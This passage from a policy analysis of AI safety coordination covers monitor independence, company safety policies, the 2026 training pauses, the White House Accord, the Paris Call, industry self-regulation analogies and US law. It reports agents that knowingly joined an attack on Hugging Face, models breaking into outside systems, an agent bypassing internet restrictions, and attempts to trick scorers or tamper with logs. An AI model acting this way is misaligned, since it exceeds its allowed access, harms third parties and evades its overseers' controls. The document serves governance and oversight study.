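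The other government would worry mainly about a false verdict. Even an aligned AI could give one, because its developer may intend it to overlook violations. The two sides would probably need to train the inspecting AI together, or start with a published model that neither had built for the purpose. They could also plant known violations in the files during real inspections and see whether the AI reported them, much as Kimpson's monitor can be checked with known training.

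Alternatively, each side could supply its own inspector. Suppose each inspector detected 99 per cent of violations and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest projects, and their errors were independent. Acting on an alarm from either would miss one violation in 10,000 but flag about 2 per cent of honest projects. Acting only when both raised an alarm would flag one honest project in 10,000 but miss about 2 per cent of violations. The first rule suits a decision to investigate further, and the second a decision to punish.

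Scher and Thiergart think using AI systems as inspectors depends on favourable developments in AI, such as reliable alignment. The AI would also have to resist documents written to mislead it, and a government could first test such documents on its own copy of the model.

They also suggest designing AI systems to refuse work that would violate an agreement. If AI did most of a developer's research, the developer would then need people or a version of the AI without this rule to do the prohibited work. In 2024 they thought building in such a rule would probably be feasible for existing systems after a few years of research, but might be extremely difficult for more capable ones. Alignment would make this much easier for a developer that wanted the rule. Its rivals would still need proof that every copy had the rule, perhaps through the same fingerprints that identify a model in a protected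 test.

### Whether monitors share the faults of what they watch

Developers often use one AI model to watch another built by similar methods, and sometimes to watch copies of itself. Critics object that such a monitor may share the blind spots of the model it watches. Adding monitors may not solve this. If one monitor misses 10 per cent of violations, adding a second of the same quality cuts the misses to 1 per cent, provided their errors are independent. If the second also misses half of what the first misses, the two together miss 5 per cent. If the second is an exact copy that makes the same mistakes, they still miss 10 per cent, however many more copies the developer adds.

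The Hugging Face incident provides some evidence against the strongest version of this objection. METR found agents that recognised the attack as outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. They seem to have understood what they were doing, so a similar model whose only job was to report misconduct might have reported the attack. When OpenAI later ran an automatic reviewer on records of the incident, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each case tested. These experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI already knew the cases were bad.

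Other evidence supports the objection. OpenAI blames the incident partly on messages from other agents that drew models away from their assigned goals. A monitor has to read the same messages, and one built from a similar model may be persuaded by them too. METR's AI analysts had trouble with more ordinary tasks, and one classifier was especially poor at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs. A monitor that is less capable than the agents it watches may also fail to understand what they are doing, even if it doesn't share their faults.

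OpenAI recommends using several overlapping controls that work independently, so that an agent would have to defeat all of them at once. The June and July alerts came from security tools and a service failure, not from an AI that had read the agents' reasoning. Such tools cannot detect what an agent intends, but they don't share its training, and they will matter more if agents' reasoning becomes harder to read.

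Several developers with aligned AI could also use one another's models as monitors. A rival's model would probably have somewhat different faults and would have no reason to protect the developer it was watching. It would need access to that developer's secrets, so it would have to work under the same restrictions as the jointly trusted inspector. Models trained on much of the same text, or on each other's answers, could still make many of the same mistakes. Developers could measure this overlap by testing all the monitors on the same set of planted violations and counting the ones that every monitor missed.

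## Getting company leaders to adopt safety procedures

OpenAI's security tools raised alarms before its agents broke into Hugging Face, but no rule required the staff who saw the alarms to stop the tests. Monitoring is useful only if someone has decided beforehand what counts as a warning, who must act on it and what has to stop. Companies settle these questions in their safety procedures, which leaders can adopt or abandon quickly.

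### What a full set contains

Most published procedures start with capability thresholds, which are abilities that would make a system too dangerous to handle without extra protection, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Each threshold has to be specific enough to test. Staff would argue about whether each model had "dangerous knowledge of chemistry". If the threshold is instead significant help to someone with a chemistry degree, testers can ask such people to plan the production of a toxin, with and without the model, and compare the plans.

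Tests have to be frequent enough to catch an ability before it passes the threshold. Suppose a model's success rate on a dangerous task doubles every four months and the company tests every six. The rate can then grow by a factor of about 2.8 between tests, so a company that wants protections in place before the rate reaches 20 per cent must act on any result above 7 per cent. Testers also need to bring out everything the model can do, for instance by giving it tools and undoing its training to refuse, because otherwise a low score may only mean that the test was weak.

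Security measures protect the model's weights from theft. Even an aligned model needs this protection, because a thief could use it in ways its developer never intended. Monitoring has to cover the company's own use of a model as well as its customers' use, since the company may run a model internally for months before selling it.

The conditions for slowing or stopping should specify what stops (training, internal use or sales) and what evidence would allow work to resume. Companies also need to choose who decides whether those conditions are met. Under Anthropic's 2024 rules, the chief executive and a designated officer judged whether safeguards were good enough. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, management decides, and a board committee oversees the process. A chief executive with a product launch at stake has a motive to interpret a threshold loosely. It would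 be safer to let a separate officer stop the work and require the chief executive to persuade the board before restarting it.

### An if-then commitment in practice

An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model reaches a certain ability, the company will put certain protections in place before going further. Anthropic carried one out in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) required stronger protections for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

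In a small trial described in Opus 4's system card, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those without a model scored 25 per cent on average, and those with Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but unlike with earlier models, it could not rule this out, and it considered that sufficient reason to act.

Anthropic applied the protections on the day of release. Separate programs screened conversations in real time for help with such weapons. Two people had to approve access to the weights, and the company limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Because the weights are a large file, a thief would need longer to copy them, and staff would have a better chance of noticing.

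Putting the burden of proof on the developer made an imprecise threshold workable. But about a week before the release, Anthropic had narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered some insiders with access to the systems that process the weights. Stopping a skilled insider is hard, so the company may have had good reasons, but nobody outside it could have prevented the change. The commitment was also fairly easy to keep, because the protections already existed and sales could begin at once. It would have been much harder if Anthropic had lacked the protections and had to stop.

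### Restraint that depends on rivals

A company that stops alone may fall behind without making anyone safer, so several companies have reserved the right to change their safety requirements in response to what others do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, and must announce the adjustment publicly. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar clause, under which the company would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

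Anthropic went further in version 3.0 of the RSP, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It dropped the promise, made in earlier versions, to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company now relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models.

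There is a reasonable case for the change. The old pledge gave false comfort if Anthropic would not have stopped while its rivals kept advancing, and stopping would have left frontier development to companies that might take less care. Whether a clause of this kind helps companies maintain restraint depends largely on what triggers it.

A clause that lets companies suspend their precautions when a rival breaches its commitments works like retaliation in the repeated game. With the earlier example payoffs (t = 5, c = 3, p = 1) and δ = 0.9, a permanent suspension deters cheating if the chance of detection is at least 11 per cent. If companies restore their precautions after five periods, the required chance rises to 27 per cent, and after two periods to 58 per cent. A one-period suspension would not deter cheating even if detection were certain. A clause that allows for reconciliation can therefore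 sustain restraint, but only if the suspension lasts long enough and companies can detect breaches.

A clause that releases a company from its promise to pause when it lacks a significant lead can release every company without any of them breaking the promise. Suppose two companies are level and each would gladly pause if the other did. Neither has a significant lead, so neither has to pause, and both carry on. Yet the race models suggest that restraint is most needed when rivals are nearly level. The promise would not bind a company that is ahead for long either. If the company leads by six months and considers three months significant, its promise would lapse after a three-month pause if its rival kept working at normal speed.

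Clauses can also trigger one another. Suppose five companies will drop a precaution once 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 of the others, respectively, have dropped it. The first company, which has either no tolerance for others' failures or no interest in safety, drops it at once. The second company then does the same, followed by the third, until all five have dropped it. If the second company had instead waited for two others, only the first would have dropped the precaution. Mistakes about whether companies have broken the rules make such a chain more likely. If each of a company's five rivals has an independent 5 per cent chance each year of wrongly appearing to break the rules, the chance that at least one will do so in a given year is about 23 per cent.

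Companies can also promise to join a pause if others do. This carries little risk because no company would have to stop alone, but everyone may wait for someone else to start. Setting a start date, or having an outside body announce when enough companies have agreed, would solve this. That might be enough in a stag hunt, where each company prefers to pause as long as the others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would still want to cheat once the pause had begun, so they would also need verification.

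A clause that lets a company relax its precautions when a rival does would be safest if it applied only after an outsider had confirmed the rival's breach, and loosened only the precaution the rival had dropped. It would also leave some protections unconditional, such as securing model weights against theft, which a company has good reason to do whatever its rivals do. By these standards, the lead condition in Anthropic's RSP 3.0 is more likely to weaken restraint than to sustain it, although it may be a more candid description of what Anthropic would do than the old pledge was.

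### Leaders call for a slower pace

Many people inside these companies want help with this problem. In July 2026, employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that had 1,171 signatures by the end of the month. It warns that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They include Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

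The signatories asked for the means to slow down but did not commit to slowing down. The request was still useful because it showed each company that senior people at its rivals shared its worry. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave this as a reason for signing, and added that companies should start designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes a three-step plan from an essay Amodei published in September. First, frontier companies would admit embedded evaluators. Next, they would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from the United States and other democratic governments. Finally, those governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

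Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. He thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons, was the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that develops improved versions of itself would be harder still. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice relatively little strategic advantage. That is true if both sides slow down by a similar proportion, but if only the leader slowed by a fifth, it would lose more than two months of its lead every year.

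Anthropic committed to the step on evaluators without waiting for anyone else, which avoided the problem of every company waiting for another to start. Altman called it a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same, which reduced Anthropic's disadvantage from having gone first. He also said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry-wide slowdown others had called for was unnecessary, and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model. His example shows that a company can hold back without an agreement. But it doesn't cover the case of a company that wants to hold back but fears its rivals would use the time to overtake it.

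### What an embedded evaluator adds

Amodei's evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, so they would be much more likely than occasional visitors to find a problem. If a company neglected a precaution for two weeks during the year, an outsider who visited for six days at a random time would have only about a 5 per cent chance of being there during the lapse. A permanent evaluator would always be there, but might still not notice. In the repeated game, a 5 per cent chance of detection would not deter even the patient developer in the main example.

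An embedded evaluator could also tell rival companies whether a developer had followed an agreed rule without revealing how well its models performed. But an embedded evaluator may not be independent, because the company may control which systems the evaluator can open, pay the evaluator's employer, or withhold findings as confidential. Mowshowitz criticised OpenAI's November agreements for limiting access. A useful contract would let evaluators choose what to examine, warn the board directly, and say publicly when the company had refused a request. It would also bar the company from ending the arrangement because it disliked a finding.

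### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in the summer of 2026, after their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI announced on 18 August that for two weeks it had paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), it also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and for several weeks had paused the riskier simulated settings in which its models practise tasks.

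In late September, OpenAI announced a wider pause after an agent in training got around restrictions on internet access. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the pause applied to OpenAI's most capable models and covered all other training, testing and use that involved tools. The company set no end date and said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

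The pauses are evidence that leaders will give up some time when a danger is immediate and comes from their own systems. They are weaker evidence that leaders would accept a long or industry-wide pause. The August pauses lasted weeks and covered only part of each company's work, and each company decided for itself what to stop and when to restart. A rival could not easily have checked that the work had stopped, or that the safeguards justified resuming it. Stopping after an incident is also easier to defend to investors than stopping because a test result suggests one might follow.

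### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of controls and audits. On 3 December, the government's AI task force met the companies and set dates for them, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

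| Layer | What each company promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
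| External auditor | To have an independent outsider assess the controls | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and see that problems are fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

Under company procedures, managers often judge their own work, and the layers address this important weakness. Zuckerberg, who had doubted the need for a slowdown two weeks earlier, signed the accord and welcomed it as a significant positive step, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. He may have found audits easier to accept because they do not by themselves require anyone to slow down.

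Trump called the accord "morally binding", but The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it contains no penalties, names no agency to supervise compliance and sets no detailed standards for what an auditor must test. Even with the December dates, Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes the news site Semafor, still calls the accord nonbinding. Companies are also to hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the controls, so a company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm with a narrow brief and little access.

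### The Paris Call

Some of the same companies made broader promises in Paris on 9 November. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published after a meeting that President Macron hosted, commits governments, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) lists the rest of the commitments. Developers agreed to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, create ways to shut them down and strengthen internal oversight. The signatories would collect evaluation results in a public repository, leaving out sensitive details, and improve early warnings of serious incidents. Governments plan to provide secure channels for whistleblowers.

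*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the ten companies that signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Six countries also signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Britain and Japan attended the meeting and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but none of their countries signed. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Of the six companies in the White House Accord, only OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call.

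The French safety group CeSIA said that the Call was too weak. As Stanciuc notes, it sets no shared limits on risk, so two companies could both keep their commitments while accepting very different levels of risk. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, wrote that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, or how well they could work without the two countries that lead AI development. The promise to create ways of shutting systems down is more concrete than most, since an outsider could ask a company to demonstrate one. But a shutdown mechanism is useful only if somebody has agreed when to use it, and the Call leaves that to each developer.

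### The planned standards authority

A shared standards body could supply some of the detail that the accord and the Call lack. In mid-September, OpenAI said publicly that the largest AI companies were working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited unnamed sources who said the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

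*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the three companies' plan for a standards body, whose name is still tentative. Its standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of external auditors. The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

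As of early December, neither the companies nor any major news organisation appears to have announced the authority's launch. The authority is modelled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American brokerage firms, but FINRA can fine and expel brokers because federal law backs it. Stan found no description of the new authority's enforcement powers. If it could only publish standards, a company could leave or never join. It might still gain some influence by certifying auditors, because a company that had promised to hire an auditor would have to explain choosing an uncertified one.

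### How well companies have kept earlier promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight voluntary commitments they made to the White House from 2023 onwards. The scores were based on specific criteria for each commitment and on what the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was only a little over half. On the commitment to protect model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

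Those figures cover only what companies could demonstrate in public, and the companies may have done more. A company has good reason to keep some security details private, so a zero for protecting weights doesn't mean it had no protection. But outsiders, including rivals deciding whether to keep their own promises, can't give credit for measures they can't see. An embedded evaluator could confirm such measures without publishing them.

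*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) assessed the quality of 12 companies' published safety procedures, using 65 criteria based on how other dangerous industries manage risk. The companies scored between 8 and 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent. Most companies had not stated in numbers how much risk they would accept or specified which AI abilities would make them pause development.

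A company can do well on one kind of score and badly on the other, because undemanding promises are easier to keep. A company could score perfectly on compliance after removing every difficult commitment from its policy, and Anthropic's risk of noncompliance fell when it dropped a promise to pause. Both studies predate the events of 2026, and neither could measure what companies would do if keeping a promise meant losing the lead.

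### Why leaders adopt procedures, and what alignment would change

Fear of accidents was probably leaders' strongest motive for adopting safety procedures in 2026. ABC News notes that the September agreement among leaders followed the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that the technology threatened humanity, and the summer's pauses followed misconduct by the companies' own models. This motive would weaken most if alignment seemed solved. Leaders would still have reason to fear the next generation of systems, but several years without a serious accident would make it harder to persuade a board to pay for precautions. Alignment might also seem solved before it is, in which case companies would relax their precautions too early.

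Fewer accidents would mean fewer claims for damages. But a developer whose system reliably does what the developer intends could no longer blame harm on unpredictable software, which might make it easier to hold the company liable for deliberate misuse. The governments that signed the Paris Call promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm. Londono (2026) suggests in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the US Federal Trade Commission could hold companies to their public promises. That possibility gives leaders a reason to keep following the procedures they have announced, and perhaps also to announce fewer of them.

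Staff can press for precautions because their employers find them hard to replace. The 1,171 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* included such employees. Alignment would weaken this pressure because some employees would stop worrying, and those who still feared misuse or concentrated power would have less leverage if aligned AI could do their work. According to the statement, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, so employees have more influence over safety procedures now than they may have later.

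Customers and investors give company leaders reasons both for and against adopting safety procedures. They dislike products that misbehave, and OpenAI said it would put off its stock market listing this year while it continued its safety work. But the prospect of record-breaking listings also encourages companies to pursue growth. Once models were reliable, customers would have little reason to pay for safety measures they don't notice, such as protection against a foreign spy or limits on what an owner may do.

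Pressure from rivals is the motive most likely to last after alignment succeeds. Altman matched Anthropic's pledge soon after Amodei made it, and no company wants to look less careful than its closest competitor while the public is worried. If alignment succeeded, the public might worry less, but developers would have more reason to fear each other's systems, because an aligned system could reliably carry out a hostile order. A company or state that feared this would want proof that its rivals were showing restraint, and could offer proof of its own restraint in exchange.

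Most present safety procedures would need rewriting to prevent developers from misusing aligned models. The White House Accord, for example, asks companies to ensure that models behave as intended and do not enter other systems in unintended ways. An executive who ordered an aligned model to break into a competitor's network could argue that the model had behaved as intended. Procedures for aligned systems would need to restrict what a developer may ask its models to do, require more than one person to approve dangerous instructions, and require that records of those instructions go to someone the chief executive cannot dismiss. Leaders could adopt such rules now, while fear of accidents still makes precautions easier to justify.

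## Making voluntary procedures binding

When Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, nobody outside the company could hold it to that promise. A binding rule has to remain in force when a company gets a new chief executive, has a bad quarter or faces a new rival, so someone outside the company must be able to detect a breach and impose a serious penalty. Three American industries have tried to bind their own members, with very different results.

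### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the nuclear industry had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), as a presidential commission had recommended. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff on loan from other plants. The team spends about two weeks watching operators, maintenance and training, then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

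Between visits, INPO collects data on equipment, power output and incidents. ANS's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes a system that lets a company compare its reactors with each other and with the rest of the industry. When INPO finds a large enough gap, it tells the plant in writing what to improve. It keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the industry's chief executives at an annual meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face the others.

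The others care because they would share the cost of an accident. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more than about $500 million of damage, every reactor owner in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. The nuclear commentator Devanney, a harsh critic of the federal regulator, adds that a plant outside INPO would be nearly impossible to insure.

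Suppose a company could spend $30 million a year on a precaution that cuts its yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 2 to 1 per cent. This would reduce total expected losses by $100 million a year. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying $2 billion, the precaution would save it only $20 million a year, less than it spends, so it would decline. If nine other companies had to pay the remaining $8 billion, the precaution would save them $80 million a year together, and they would have good reason to inspect the company and insist that it take the precaution.

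Peer pressure still fails sometimes. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner a severe critique, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO can also pass its findings to the NRC, though it rarely does.

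Emergency reactor shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. Nobody can say how much INPO contributed, because every operator joined and there is no comparison group. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade body, NEI, credits INPO along with a strong regulator and the companies' own safety culture. When a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling, the commission's co-chairman said such a body would have to add to strong federal regulation, not replace it, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

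### Chemicals

The chemical industry started its Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association made the programme a condition of membership for its roughly 180 companies. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) explains that the programme's codes listed over 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution, so a company could meet the rule on reducing waste by using less office paper.

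Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the result. The association had never expelled a member for breaking the codes. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association invited the public to track its members, but when campaigners phoned 187 facilities for PIRG's *Trust Us, Don't Track Us* (1998), at 72 of them they could not reach anyone to answer their questions.

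King and Lenox compared members with chemical companies that had not joined, using the toxic emissions that plants report to the government. Members cut their pollution more slowly than non-members. But companies with worse problems may have been keener to join, and when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, they found that membership had no significant effect either way. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. Membership could even make things worse by making careless companies look like careful ones.

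Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* later tested this with data on 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms between 1988 and 2001. To separate the programme's effect from existing differences between companies that joined and those that did not, the study used conditions at a company's other plants. For example, pressure on a plant in New Jersey might lead its owner to join but should not directly change emissions from the owner's plant in Louisiana. The study found no reduction in pollution relative to plant size. In some versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution was 7 to 9 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, which would cancel more than a year of the industry's average improvement. The method assumes that cleaner techniques do not spread between a company's plants, and it uses the number of employees as a rough measure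 of output.

In a separate study, the same two economists found that membership did reduce the frequency of accidents, by more than half. The difference makes sense, because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Like pollution, the misuse of aligned AI would mostly harm outsiders.

By 2002 the industry had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Neither study covers the revised programme in depth.

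### Brokerage

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the model for the planned AI standards authority, is a private body funded by brokerage firms. Its power comes from federal law, which requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association. FINRA is the only such association, so a firm it expels can no longer do business with the public.

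FINRA's examiners inspect members' records. If they find a breach, enforcement staff can bring a complaint before a hearing panel. The firm can appeal the panel's decision to a FINRA council, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, and finally to a court. Penalties include fines, suspension and expulsion. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading company Robinhood $57 million, the largest fine it had imposed until then.

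Two court rulings show how much FINRA depends on the state. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that FINRA cannot sue to collect its fines. Firms pay because they would otherwise lose their membership. In 2024 another appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably cannot hold so much power without government supervision. An AI authority without legal backing would lack both compulsory membership and government supervision.

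FINRA and its predecessor inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without finding his fraud, partly because he ran it through an advisory business that they did not regulate. An AI body that tested only models due for release would have a similar gap, because a developer can do a lot of harm with a model that it never releases. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) argues that bodies like FINRA can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

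### How AI compares

Self-regulation worked best when members shared losses, outsiders inspected them, breaches had a price and a government agency stood behind the private body.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals before 2002 | Brokerage | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared losses | Insurance and reputation | Reputation only | A joint fund for customers of failed firms | Reputation only |
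| Outside inspection | Regular visits by peers and regulators | None under the programme | Regular examinations | Starting, with access still limited |
| Sanctions | Costlier insurance, peer pressure, closure | Expulsion, never used | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Fines under some laws; none under the White House Accord |
| State power | The NRC can close a plant | General environmental law | The SEC approves rules and hears appeals | The EU and some US states, but no federal AI safety statute |

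AI developers share a reputation, as the calls for regulation after the Hugging Face attack showed, but they don't share the cost of one another's accidents. Governments could require them to insure one another against catastrophes, as reactor owners do, and the insurers would then want inspections. Insurance usually excludes deliberate harm, though, so it would do little to deter a developer from ordering its aligned system to attack someone.

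INPO also had an advantage that AI developers lack. When it began, most American electricity companies had regional monopolies, so they lost little by showing one another their weaknesses. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff. Brokers also compete, but they stay in FINRA because the law requires it. Developers would probably need something closer to FINRA's legal backing than to INPO's peer pressure.

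### What the law now requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes close to making voluntary procedures binding. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and the state can fine it for breaking its own framework. The developer may still weaken the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The state could therefore fine a company for secretly breaking a promise to pause, but not for openly withdrawing it.

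| Law | Main threshold | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum fine | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | From January 2027 |
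| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Without undue delay | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |

The American fines are tiny for a large company. A developer with $50 billion of annual revenue takes in $1 million in under eleven minutes, while the EU's maximum fine would cost it $1.5 billion, or about eleven days' revenue. If skipping a precaution saved $20 million and the chance of being caught were one in five, only a fine above $100 million would remove the incentive to skip it. The European Commission can also demand information, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

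Most of these duties require developers to disclose information. Illinois has gone further by requiring independent audits, and California is setting up a registry of AI auditors. Both address the main weakness of Responsible Care, which was that companies assessed themselves, though auditors may still be lenient with clients who can replace them.

State laws are also vulnerable to federal politics. A December 2025 executive order directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. In February 2026 the White House called a Utah bill "unfixable", and it died in the state senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. The bill would have required public safety plans and incident reports from developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP.

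The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. Its threshold is also 10^26 FLOP. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says it would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing safety assessments. The commerce secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would resemble the NRC's power to close a nuclear plant, and it would cover models that the developer never releases.

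The dispute over the bill is largely about whether states can add their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, which the original text would have barred. On 19 November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

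Industry wants a single national standard. At a debate in December, the head of a technology trade group argued that conflicting state rules cost small companies most, while the Utah bill's author objected to an earlier proposal to freeze state laws for three years, calling that period "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A federal minimum that states may exceed would be more robust for safety, because one change of government in Washington could not remove every rule at once.

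Existing law gives companies some further reason to follow their procedures. On 3 December the Justice Department issued guidance on how prosecutors should judge a company's controls on AI. According to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026), the guidance mainly concerns limits on what systems may do alone, continuous monitoring and independent testing. The guidance creates no new offence, and the department can withdraw it without a vote in Congress.

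### When cooperation breaks antitrust law

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies can face criminal fines, and customers can sue for three times their losses. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat some agreements as illegal whatever their purpose, including a bare agreement to restrict output. They judge other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

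Under antitrust law, a joint promise to slow the development of better models looks a lot like an agreement to restrict output, and good motives may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, despite the society's argument that price competition led to unsafe work. Companies face less legal risk if they fund safety research together and each sets its own timetable. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives registered joint research some protection, but it does not clearly cover an agreement about pace.

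Sharing technical information about threats is legally safer still. In 2014 the antitrust agencies said that companies could exchange information about cyberattacks without much legal risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that this statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development, their models' abilities or release dates. A developer could therefore warn its rivals that AI agents had found a way out of a common type of test environment, but should be much more careful about discussing when it will launch its next model.

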